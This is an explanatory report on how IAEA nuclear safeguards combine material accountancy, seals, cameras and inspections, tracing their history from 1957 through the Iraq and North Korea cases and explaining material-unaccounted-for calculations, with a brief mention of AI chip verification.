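# How IAEA safeguards combine material accountancy, seals, cameras and inspections, and what carries over to AI chips

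## What nuclear safeguards check and the tools they use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Its Statute, in force since 1957, requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The IAEA's checks against military use are called safeguards. A state under safeguards reports to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit the reactors, plants and stores to compare those reports with the material itself, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

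Civil and military nuclear programmes use the same two elements, uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, an isotope that readily undergoes fission, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is classed as low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is classed as highly enriched uranium (HEU), which a weapon-maker could use without enriching it further. Plutonium is very rare in nature but forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A state with a full civil fuel cycle therefore has much of what a weapons programme would need.

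### Agreements and the meaning of diversion

The IAEA inspects under an agreement with each state. Most of these agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These parties do so through comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA counted 182 states with one in force in 2024. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the material, equipment or plants they list. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have made voluntary offers, under which each state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA selects from the list.

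Even a comprehensive agreement does not apply full safeguards to all nuclear material. According to the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the full procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication, so mines and ore mills fall outside them. A state may also use material for a military purpose that its agreement does not forbid, such as naval propulsion, but it must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. The ordinary safeguards procedures then lapse only while the material stays in that use.

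Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, or "for purposes unknown". Because of the last three words, the inspectorate does not have to prove a weapons purpose, which would require evidence about intentions and about workshops it may never see. It is enough that material has left peaceful use and nobody can account for it. Under item-specific agreements, by contrast, using the listed material to further any military purpose counts as diversion.

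A state could also pursue a weapon without taking material from a declared stock. It could slip undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiate them and remove them with the plutonium inside, which the IAEA calls misuse. It could also build an undeclared plant. The IAEA therefore has to judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Bookkeeping, seals and cameras mainly test correctness, since they all start from material the state has already reported. To check completeness, the IAEA relies heavily on the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and wider access.

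The IAEA reports its conclusions each year so that other governments, including neighbours and rivals, have an independent judgement to compare with a state's own claims. The reports also mean that a government tempted to cheat must consider the risk of early discovery. The IAEA describes what it provides as "credible assurances" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is not possible.

### How much material, and how soon

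No inspectorate can track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a threshold called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of a nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, in the sense that the possibility cannot be ruled out.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
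| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

These quantities allow for the material that a weapon-maker would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture, and they are not the same as critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction. For enriched uranium they count only the uranium-235, so stockpiles cannot be compared by total weight alone. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5% when Israel began its attacks on Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. If each stock was enriched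 to the top of its range, the smaller one contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, while the larger one, though nearly fourteen times as heavy, amounted to about four.

Forms of nuclear material also differ in conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn them into the finished metal components of a weapon. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU metal, 1 to 3 weeks for oxides and other unirradiated compounds, and 1 to 3 months for plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months because it needs further enrichment first. These figures assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the processes on substitute materials, and finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the diverted material and assemble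 the device.

The shorter the conversion time, the more often the IAEA has to check. It sets a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The goal for HEU is one month, as the IAEA reminded Iran in a letter of 30 July 2025, when its verification work there had been at a standstill for more than six weeks. Plutonium oxide is in the same range of conversion times as HEU oxide, so by the same reasoning it needs checking about as often.

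A month between inspections is longer than the one to three weeks that a fully prepared state would need to convert oxide into metal components, so a state that diverted material the day after an inspection could in principle finish before the next one. The IAEA describes timeliness goals as performance targets that set how often and how intensively it should verify. They do not guarantee that it will detect a diversion in time, though a state that does not meet all the assumptions behind the conversion times would need longer than estimated.

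Frequent checks work best against abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a whole significant quantity at once. The IAEA must also look for protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period.

### Countable items and loose material

How easily a state could hide a slow diversion depends on the type of site. At an item facility, such as most reactors, all nuclear material stays in identifiable units that remain intact while they are there. Fuel arrives at a power reactor in assemblies, and inspectors can count them, identify them and check that each is still whole. If one is missing, measurement error can't explain the shortfall. To hide the removal, a state would have to put a dummy in its place, and inspectors look for dummies by measuring the radiation that real fuel gives off.

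Bulk facilities handle nuclear material in loose form, as a liquid, a gas, a powder, or pellets too numerous to label individually. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium as the solution passes through tanks and pipes. The operator and inspectors have to measure the material because they cannot count it, and every measurement has some error. Plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can mostly only estimate the amount. The recorded and measured stocks therefore seldom match exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and someone removing small amounts over time could hide the losses within it.

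The same material can move between the bulk and item categories. For example, plutonium oxide powder is bulk material on a process line and becomes an item once it is in a closed, numbered container.

### One container between two visits

Suppose a container with 2 kg of plutonium, as oxide powder, arrives at the store of a plant that makes reactor fuel. Four such containers would hold one significant quantity. Each step in this example uses measures that the IAEA defines.

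When a container arrives, the operator reads its number, compares it with the shipper's papers and weighs the container. The operator then records the plutonium in grams as an increase in the stock of that material balance area, the zone for which the plant draws up a single balance. The national authority reports the change to the IAEA, which can compare it with the shipper's report. This is material accountancy, which the other safeguards measures complement. The IAEA can use it to determine what should be in the store and to find contradictions, such as a container that one plant shipped and no other plant received. It cannot establish that the powder exists, because the books would still balance if the shipper and the receiver entered the same false figure.

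An inspector then checks the entry by finding the container, reading its number, and either measuring the neutrons or gamma rays that plutonium emits or taking a small sample for laboratory analysis. This links the records to the material by giving evidence that the container held about the declared amount that day, but it is not evidence for the day after. The result can mislead even about the day of the inspection if the state has borrowed plutonium from another plant to fill a gap during the visit. The IAEA lists such borrowing among the ways to conceal a diversion.

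Before leaving, the inspector seals the lid. The container and the walls of the store form the containment, the structures that keep anyone from reaching the powder undetected. The seal guards the point where the container is meant to open. Somebody with a pair of cutters can remove it in seconds, but doing so leaves evidence. A thief might also cut through the base and leave the seal intact, so inspectors have to examine the container, the seal and the wire or fibre that joins them. An intact seal also doesn't show what was in the container when the lid closed. The IAEA sometimes seals material that it has not yet verified, to guard against changes until somebody can measure it.

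A camera above the door of the store provides surveillance while no inspector is present. Its pictures can show that someone carried a container out, and when, but not how much plutonium, if any, was inside. The camera records nothing useful if the lights fail or something blocks the lens. If the state agrees, surveillance systems can send their data to the IAEA over a secure link, so that the IAEA can detect a fault or attempted tampering before the next visit. When material is difficult to verify again, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures together.

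At the next visit, the inspector compares the records with the containers on the shelves, checks the number and the seal, and reviews the pictures. If everything agrees, the IAEA has continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that the container and its contents are the ones it verified before. The inspector then has less need to repeat the earlier measurement, which is a large saving where measuring is slow or exposes staff to radiation. But a mistake in that measurement carries forward unnoticed for as long as the seal stays intact.

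If the inspector had found the seal broken, that alone would not have proved theft. Staff may have cut it in an emergency, in which case the IAEA should be told by the fastest means available. But inspectors could no longer rely on the old measurement and would have to measure the contents again. They face the same task on a far larger scale in Iran, where the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the sites attacked in June 2025. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing. The Turkish newspaper Dünya reported in *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* that, by September 2026, inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the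 Bushehr power plant in June.

### The scale of the work

The IAEA sums up its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. The 2025 statement covers 190 states, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report. In those states, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", its term for places that usually use only small amounts of nuclear material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), citing a video shown at the symposium, reports that in 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua gives the number of states as 191, which matches the IAEA's count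 of states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

The visits average about two a year for each location. The number varies widely, since a store of separated plutonium needs far more attention than a laboratory with a few grams, but the average shows how much of the year passes without an inspector on site. For 2024 the IAEA had reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations. The number of locations has risen without a proportional rise in visits.

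In 2025, the IAEA drew conclusions of differing strength for 179 of the 190 states. For 75 states, all with an additional protocol, it found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 63 with an additional protocol, and 32 with only a comprehensive agreement, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for the other 11, which still use the original text of a simplified protocol written for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA considers that text too limited to support a finding.

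### Why AI proposals cite this system

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to train or run large AI models. Developers of the most capable models install these chips in data centres by the thousand. If governments agreed to limit or monitor how such models are trained or run, each would want to verify that the others were complying. The IAEA has long done this for nuclear technology, which also has both civil and military uses. Proposals for AI agreements cite the IAEA for that reason, and because chips, like fuel assemblies, are physical objects that an inspector could number, count and seal.

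## How the combination developed, from 1957 to the present

Governments began to discuss nuclear safeguards twelve years before the IAEA existed. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy, including inspection. The IAEA's 1957 Statute gave it the power to send inspectors into a state, examine the design of plants, require operating records, and have access to the places and data it needed to check the accounts. Bytchkov and Carlson point out in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the IAEA could use these powers only in a state that had signed a safeguards agreement. The Statute provided for such agreements in three cases: when the IAEA supplied the material or equipment itself, when the parties to a deal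 between states asked for safeguards, or when a state volunteered.

### Safeguards on named items

Countries that exported reactors and fuel in the 1950s already made their customers promise peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors to check. The IAEA drew on that experience, and its early safeguards likewise covered only the supplied items, not the rest of the importing state's nuclear programme.

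When the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, debated the first draft procedures, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries attacked them as onerous and as discriminating against countries without their own nuclear industry. The Board approved a first version on 31 January 1961 and published it as information circular INFCIRC/26. Its detailed rules covered only research reactors, and the IAEA added large reactors in 1964. A working group that the Board had set up in February 1964 then reviewed the whole system. The Board provisionally approved the result, set out in the IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System*, which became INFCIRC/66 in 1965. Revisions extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to conversion and fuel-fabrication plants in 1968.

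Under these documents, safeguards on a supplied reactor extended to the plutonium that formed in its fuel and to any plant that later processed that fuel. But a state could lawfully run a second reactor next door, with fuel from another source, and keep inspectors out of it.

The drafters had more trouble with the purpose of the checks. Under the Statute, no safeguarded item was to "further any military purpose". Bytchkov and Carlson list some uses this might cover, including depleted uranium in munitions, tests of military materials in a research reactor, and a submarine's power plant. To police them all, inspectors would have needed a list of forbidden uses with a visible sign of each, and neither INFCIRC/26 nor INFCIRC/66 supplied one. (After India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, the IAEA rewrote the standard clause to rule out explosives of any kind.) The removal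 of nuclear material was much easier to check. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so inspectors can detect and characterise them, and can check whether the quantity recorded in the books is in the building. The IAEA therefore built its methods on material accountancy well before any treaty required it to.

### The bargain of 1970–71

The NPT made the task larger because it required non-nuclear-weapon states that joined to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The Board set up a committee, open to every member state, to work out what the new agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part in the committee, which first met in June 1970, according to the IAEA (1971). After 82 sessions it agreed on a text, which the Board approved in April 1971. The text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is usually known as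 INFCIRC/153, and every comprehensive safeguards agreement under the NPT follows it.

The industrial states without nuclear weapons had considerable bargaining power in these talks. Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, wrote in *Safeguards* (1971) that several states with large nuclear industries had signed the treaty but would ratify it only if they found the safeguards satisfactory. They feared that inspections would hold back their industries and expose commercial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither problem. The United States and Britain tried to address these fears by offering to put their own civil plants under safeguards.

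In the same set of articles as Ungerer, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company set out what industry wanted instead. He argued that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter" and rely largely on each state's own accounts, checked statistically. He thought inspectors were only one means among many, and doubted that occasional human observation was the most reliable. He also wanted the rules to be objective and apply to everyone in the same way.

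Much of this went into the agreement. Routine inspectors may go only to strategic points, which the state and the IAEA agree on in advance. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect industrial secrets, and must propose someone else if a state objects to an inspector. The agreement also limits the amount of routine inspection. Each state must run a national system of accounts, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings, though it also makes independent measurements. According to the IAEA, the idea was that a national organisation would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards.

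Paragraphs 28 to 30 rank the tools. Paragraph 28 sets the aim, which is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. For this, paragraph 29 makes material accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's work is the amount of material unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy.

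An earlier draft had emphasised accountancy more. Bytchkov and Carlson, drawing on a 1984 study of the negotiations, report that the stated objective was at first only to measure material unaccounted for. The negotiators changed it to detecting diversion because that was more general and procedures other than accounting could contribute to it. This gave seals and cameras a recognised but secondary role.

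Material accountancy also suited what the parties wanted. They regarded nuclear material as the main hurdle to a weapon, so they wanted to know above all whether any was missing, which only a balance of measured quantities can show. Accounts suited industry too, because operators keep them anyway and inspectors can check them at a few agreed points without moving freely through the plant. A balance also gives the IAEA a number that it can calculate by the same method in Japan as in Sweden, while seals and cameras yield no comparable figure. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still found the contribution of containment and surveillance very hard to quantify, although it thought that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone would underrate them.

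The text required the IAEA to ensure that states' declarations were complete, but its routine procedures mainly tested whether they were correct. This mismatch mattered little for twenty years. The opening paragraphs oblige the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities and oblige the IAEA to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. During the talks, one state proposed limiting inspection to the material that a government reported, and the committee rejected this. Yet nearly all the procedures in the second half of the document start from the state's report.

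### Spent fuel and the growth of routine

Spent fuel gave seals and cameras a larger part in practice, though the ranking on paper did not change. Power reactors discharge used fuel regularly, and fuel that is not reprocessed accumulates in ponds and later in closed casks. The fuel contains plutonium, so the IAEA has to keep checking it for as long as it is there. Telling a real assembly from a dummy under several metres of water was hard, and Bytchkov and Carlson list the lack of an adequate method among the IAEA's standing problems of the early 1980s. A viewing device that detects the faint glow of irradiated fuel in water came into effective use between 1984 and 1986, and the IAEA added the spent fuel attribute tester around 1990.

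These devices helped only where an inspector could still get at the fuel. Once an operator has closed the fuel inside a storage cask or put it somewhere hard to reach, measuring it again may be impossible, and the IAEA depends on continuity of knowledge. If a camera failed, as cameras of that period often did, the IAEA could not restore that knowledge by measuring the fuel. It therefore came to apply two measures together to such material, chosen so that one fault could not disable both. A power cut, for example, stops a camera but does not affect a metal seal. In these stores, the IAEA relied mainly on the "complementary" measures between measurements, which might be many years apart.

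The IAEA also had to decide how much checking was enough. It began reporting on its own performance with a special report covering 1976, which found no diversion of a significant quantity in any of the 41 states it had inspected. It developed performance indicators to help governments judge how much weight to give such a finding. Larrimore writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that practice still varied around the world when Jon Jennekens took over the safeguards department in 1987, and that Jennekens set up a project, with Larrimore as technical secretary, to write criteria that every inspector would follow. The work took three years. The Safeguards Criteria came into force in 1991, initially through 1995, and were then extended through 1997.

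The Criteria specified what inspectors had to do at each type of facility in each accounting period. They had to audit the records, verify the stock and flows, apply seals and cameras, check the plant's design and the operator's measuring system, and evaluate the material balance. Inspectors met the quantity part of their goal if they did everything necessary to verify the material unaccounted for, and the timeliness part if they did everything necessary to detect an abrupt diversion. The indicators included at least one full stocktaking a year, a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of directly weapon-usable material, and an interval between inspections no longer than the material's conversion time.

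This was close to the objective, uniformly applied standard that Imai had asked for. But because the amount of inspection rose with the amount of declared material, the states with the largest civil programmes received most of it, and Larrimore recalls that they felt over-inspected. A country with a few research reactors received little inspection, whatever its government might be planning.

Some people had doubts about safeguards before 1991. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) reports that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, some people questioned whether safeguards would have revealed military misuse of the reactor in time for anyone to act. But those doubts concerned a declared reactor. In a paper for its 1989 General Conference, the IAEA described its inspection goals as mainly to confirm, on time, that a facility's records were correct.

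### Iraq: sound accounts and a hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive agreement in force, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s. In its statement for 1990, the IAEA reported no sign of diversion anywhere and considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution uncovered a large clandestine weapons programme. Iraq had pursued some of it at inspected sites, in buildings next to those the inspectors visited (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*).

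The IAEA's tools each failed to detect Iraq's programme for a different reason. The accounts covered only the material that Iraq had declared, so undeclared uranium could not create a discrepancy in them. The programme also used uranium at early stages of processing, before it was pure enough for full accounting to apply. Seals and cameras covered declared material in its declared place, and even if they had worked perfectly, they would have provided no evidence of activity elsewhere on the same site.

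Inspectors in Iraq were close enough to have noticed something, but their routine access ended at the agreed strategic points, and they had no ready way of asking to see the building next door. The agreement also provided for special inspections, which can go further, but by then governments and officials saw these as a confrontational step that required a compelling case from the Director General. The IAEA had little information with which to make that case. Iraq had imported a good deal of specially designed equipment for uranium conversion and for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but exporting states did not have to report such sales to the IAEA.

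Under the usual arrangements, a state did not have to provide design information for a new plant until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. A government could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant in secret before breaking its agreement.

There is some dispute over how much of the fault lay in the law and how much in the IAEA's habits. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both, but they put more of the blame on the system that member states had given the IAEA. The law limited the IAEA's access, but the IAEA also rarely used, for instance, its continuing right to recheck the design of existing plants.

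The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding hidden facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. It added that states would have more reason to divert material if checks at declared sites deteriorated until diversion was easy, a caution that applies to any later reform. Iraq had gone to the trouble and expense of a separate programme, which is consistent with the view that safeguards had made diverting its declared stock unattractive, but does not prove it.

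### North Korea: a sample against a declaration

The tools worked better in North Korea, and they did so within months. After its comprehensive agreement came into force in April 1992, the country had to submit an initial report of all its nuclear material. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples at the plant where this had happened, including swipes from equipment surfaces.

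The laboratories could date the plutonium in those samples. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, because the chemical process removes it. The isotope plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. If North Korea had separated plutonium in a single campaign, all the samples should have given roughly the same age. The samples gave several different ages, which pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea presented as coming from the same operation.

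This result depended on the accounts as much as on the chemistry, because North Korea had made a claim specific enough for the IAEA to check against independent evidence from the samples. Seals and cameras could not help, because the events had taken place before any were installed. The samples showed that there had been more campaigns than North Korea admitted, but not how much plutonium those had produced, which might have been grams or enough for a bomb.

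To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two more sites where American satellite photographs suggested the missing waste was stored. It asked for a special inspection in February 1993, and the Board supported the request even though some of the evidence came from a member state's intelligence. North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993 the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, and referred the matter to the Security Council. In 1994 a freeze on the North Korean programme superseded the dispute, and the quantity remained unsettled.

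By 1993 the IAEA had dealt with one state whose nuclear material accounts balanced while it hid a programme, and another whose accounts it had shown to be wrong but could not correct. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the IAEA's standing had let its inspectors take samples in the second state at places that the United States would almost certainly never have been allowed to visit. But it also said that better detection was fundamentally limited by how much sovereignty states were willing to give up.

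### Wider information and access

The Board began with measures it could take under existing agreements. In 1992 it affirmed that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and repeated that the IAEA had the right to make special inspections. It also asked states to provide design information much earlier, starting when they decide to build a plant. In 1993 it added a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and specialised equipment. That year the IAEA's staff started a broader review, Programme 93+2, which separated reforms that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority.

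Environmental sampling was in the first group, at least for locations inspectors could already enter, and in 1995 the Board accepted its use at all of them. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may be only thousandths of a millimetre across, and measures their isotopes. Handling nuclear material almost always spreads such particles, and they are very hard to remove completely. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4%, a particle at 60% needs explaining. There may be an innocent explanation, because equipment can carry particles from one country to another, as Iran argued about particles that inspectors found there in 2003. A swipe is good evidence that something happened but poor evidence of how much material was involved, which is nearly the reverse of a material balance.

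Access itself needed a new instrument. A committee of member states negotiated the model additional protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it that May. It works on several of the gaps that Iraq had used:

| Gap in the older agreement | What the additional protocol adds |
|---|---|
| Little information on uranium before full accounting begins, or on exempted material and some waste | Reports and access covering the fuel cycle from mines to waste sites |
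| Research and equipment-making without nuclear material stay out of sight | Reports on fuel-cycle research, future plans and the manufacture of listed equipment |
| Routine inspectors confined to strategic points | Access to every building on the site of a declared facility |
| Special inspections as the only way to reach other places | "Complementary access" elsewhere, to resolve a question or an inconsistency |
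| No duty to report exports of specialised equipment | Reports on exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material |

Under the protocol, inspectors can normally go beyond declared sites only to resolve a question that the state's information has left open. The negotiators also removed a good deal to limit costs. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA once proposed that states report both imports and exports and that it verify both, but the final text requires regular reports only on exports and does not provide for systematic verification of them. The equipment lists leave out dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. States are free to decline the protocol. By March 2009, 90 NPT parties had one in force, and the IAEA's conclusions for 2025 cover at least 138 states with one in force.

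The protocol revived the argument about what the IAEA had been entitled to do before it. The IAEA's position, that the comprehensive agreement alone gives it a duty to check completeness, fits the text better. The word "all" in the opening paragraphs, the rejected proposal of 1970–71 and the Board's decisions of the early 1990s support this reading. In its report for 2005, the IAEA said that its authority came from the comprehensive agreement but that its tools were limited without a protocol. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, defends a narrower reading of the IAEA's authority under INFCIRC/153. That reading has some force, because states seldom spend years negotiating for a right they already have. The post cites the Brookhaven study by Rosenthal and colleagues, which found that the negotiators debated the need for extra legal authority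 relatively little and that some of them wanted it made explicit.

### From integrated safeguards to the state-level concept

The new measures cost money, and governments had held the IAEA's budget to almost no real growth since 1985. States that accepted more intrusion also expected something in return. Around 2000 the IAEA developed integrated safeguards, which allow it to reduce routine inspection in a state where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. The IAEA calls this finding the broader conclusion, and it is the strongest in the agency's yearly statement. The IAEA first reached it for two states, in its report for 1999, and for seven the year after.

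The IAEA can inspect some material less often because the two findings are linked. A state that takes spent fuel from a pond still needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and the older inspection schedule assumed that a hidden one might already exist. If the IAEA is confident that none does, the state would first have to build one, so inspectors can visit the pond less often. The same reasoning applies to low-enriched uranium and hidden enrichment plants, but it justifies a much smaller reduction in inspections for separated plutonium or HEU.

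An obvious weakness is that the IAEA reduces checks it can express in numbers based on a judgement that it can't. Bytchkov and Carlson ask how much searching the IAEA should do before drawing the conclusion or repeating it the following year. Larrimore observes that the IAEA became very careful about such conclusions after the undeclared activities in Iran and Libya came to light in 2003 and 2004.

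The state-level concept, which the IAEA first mentioned by name in its report for 2004, was partly an attempt to give this a firmer basis. It starts with three aims for a state under a comprehensive agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material and activities elsewhere. Analysts then work out the "acquisition paths" by which that state could obtain weapon-usable material. A country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant would have to remove spent fuel and build a plant in secret, so the IAEA watches the fuel and looks for signs of such a plant. A country that mines uranium but has no reactors would need conversion and enrichment, so the signs would be different. The resulting plan replaces the Safeguards Criteria as the guide for inspectors, although Larrimore notes that the Criteria remain in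 use for item-specific agreements. Such a plan no longer depends on the state having an additional protocol or having first received the broader conclusion.

From 2012 several member states, most prominently Russia, began to question how this worked in practice. Under the Criteria, any government could look up which inspections a given type of plant would face. Now two states with similar reactors might be inspected different amounts because IAEA officials had assessed them differently. Critics feared that those assessments would be subjective, that intelligence from rival governments would influence them, and that the IAEA was expanding its own authority without asking. Their complaint is similar to Imai's position in 1971. Supporters could answer that inspectors had applied the same rules to Iraq as to other states and had missed its programme.

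After two years of argument in the Board and the General Conference, the IAEA (2014) formally replied that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for either side and would not change how anyone interpreted the existing ones. The IAEA would consult each state on its plan, particularly about measures in the field, and would use uniform processes for all states with the same type of agreement. This answers much of the legal objection. It does less to address the worry about judgement, since a uniform process can still lead to different results, and Bytchkov and Carlson report that very little information is available on how the IAEA turns a state's overall plan into its yearly programme of work. The IAEA also kept the 1971 bargain on the oldest question, how to rank the tools, stating that accountancy and its verification in the field "will remain at the core of safeguards implementation".

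## Material accountancy: balancing the books on nuclear material

A nuclear plant checks for missing material much as a warehouse does. Staff work out from the records how much should be there, then take stock and compare the two figures. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) also draws the comparison with stock control and financial accounts, but warns that the differences are vast. For instance, a warehouse can count its boxes exactly, whereas a bulk facility depends on measurements.

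### One accounting period

The IAEA first uses design information from the state to divide the site into material balance areas. The operator must be able to determine how much nuclear material crosses an area's boundary in each transfer, and how much is inside at each inventory. The IAEA also chooses key measurement points where the material is in a measurable form, such as an inlet tank, a product store or the point where waste leaves. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate, but they create more boundaries and so require more measurements. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors can account for what goes in and comes out.

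During the accounting period, the operator records every change in an area's stock, batch by batch. The operator records plutonium and enriched uranium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms. Some changes occur without any material being moved, as when plutonium forms in reactor fuel or plutonium-241 decays in storage. The operator also notes whether each figure comes from a measurement in that area or from another plant's label. The national authority sends these entries to the IAEA as inventory change reports.

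The opening stock plus all these changes gives the book inventory, the amount that should be present. At the end of the period, normally a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. Staff empty and clean the process equipment as far as they can, move the material to where they can measure it, and list every batch. At a large plant this takes about a week. IAEA inspectors check the list against the material at about the same time, and the state reports the list and the resulting balance to the IAEA.

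The operator can then calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Receipts here include all increases, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include all decreases, such as measured waste. Suppose an area starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg. The book inventory is 130 kg, so if staff measure 128.6 kg, MUF is 1.4 kg. A negative MUF would mean that staff had measured more than the book inventory. The measured closing stock becomes the next period's opening stock, so if staff understate it by 1 kg, MUF will be 1 kg too high this period and 1 kg too low the next.

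At an item facility, MUF should be zero, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. At a bulk facility, measurement error puts MUF above or below zero even when the operator reports honestly, so inspectors would have reason to question a plant that reported exactly zero every year. The operator, the national authority and the IAEA each have to judge whether measurement error is large enough to explain MUF.

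### Where the errors come from

A reprocessing plant first measures its plutonium in a tank of dissolved fuel. The operator bubbles air through tubes that dip into the liquid and calculates the liquid's volume from the pressure. A laboratory measures the concentration of plutonium in a sample. Multiplying the volume by the concentration gives the amount of plutonium in the batch.

Some errors in this procedure are random. One laboratory result is slightly high and the next slightly low, so the errors largely cancel over many batches. Other errors are systematic, meaning they push every result in the same direction. If the tank's calibration makes each volume 0.5% too high, the total for the year is also 0.5% too high, however many batches the operator measures.

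Systematic errors can have mundane causes. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the operator of a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany filtered its samples before analysis. This removed specks of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in them. At Rokkasho, a much larger plant in northern Japan, tests showed that air was collecting under protective sheaths around the tubes in the input tank and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

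Operators can measure some material only poorly or not at all. For example, they usually estimate hold-up, the plutonium left in pipes and filters, from a model of the equipment. When a fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes, the enclosures where staff handle it. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that by 2009 the French Atomic Energy Commission had recovered 22 kg and thought the total might reach 39 kg. Plutonium also leaves in waste, such as the pieces of metal cladding that remain after the fuel dissolves.

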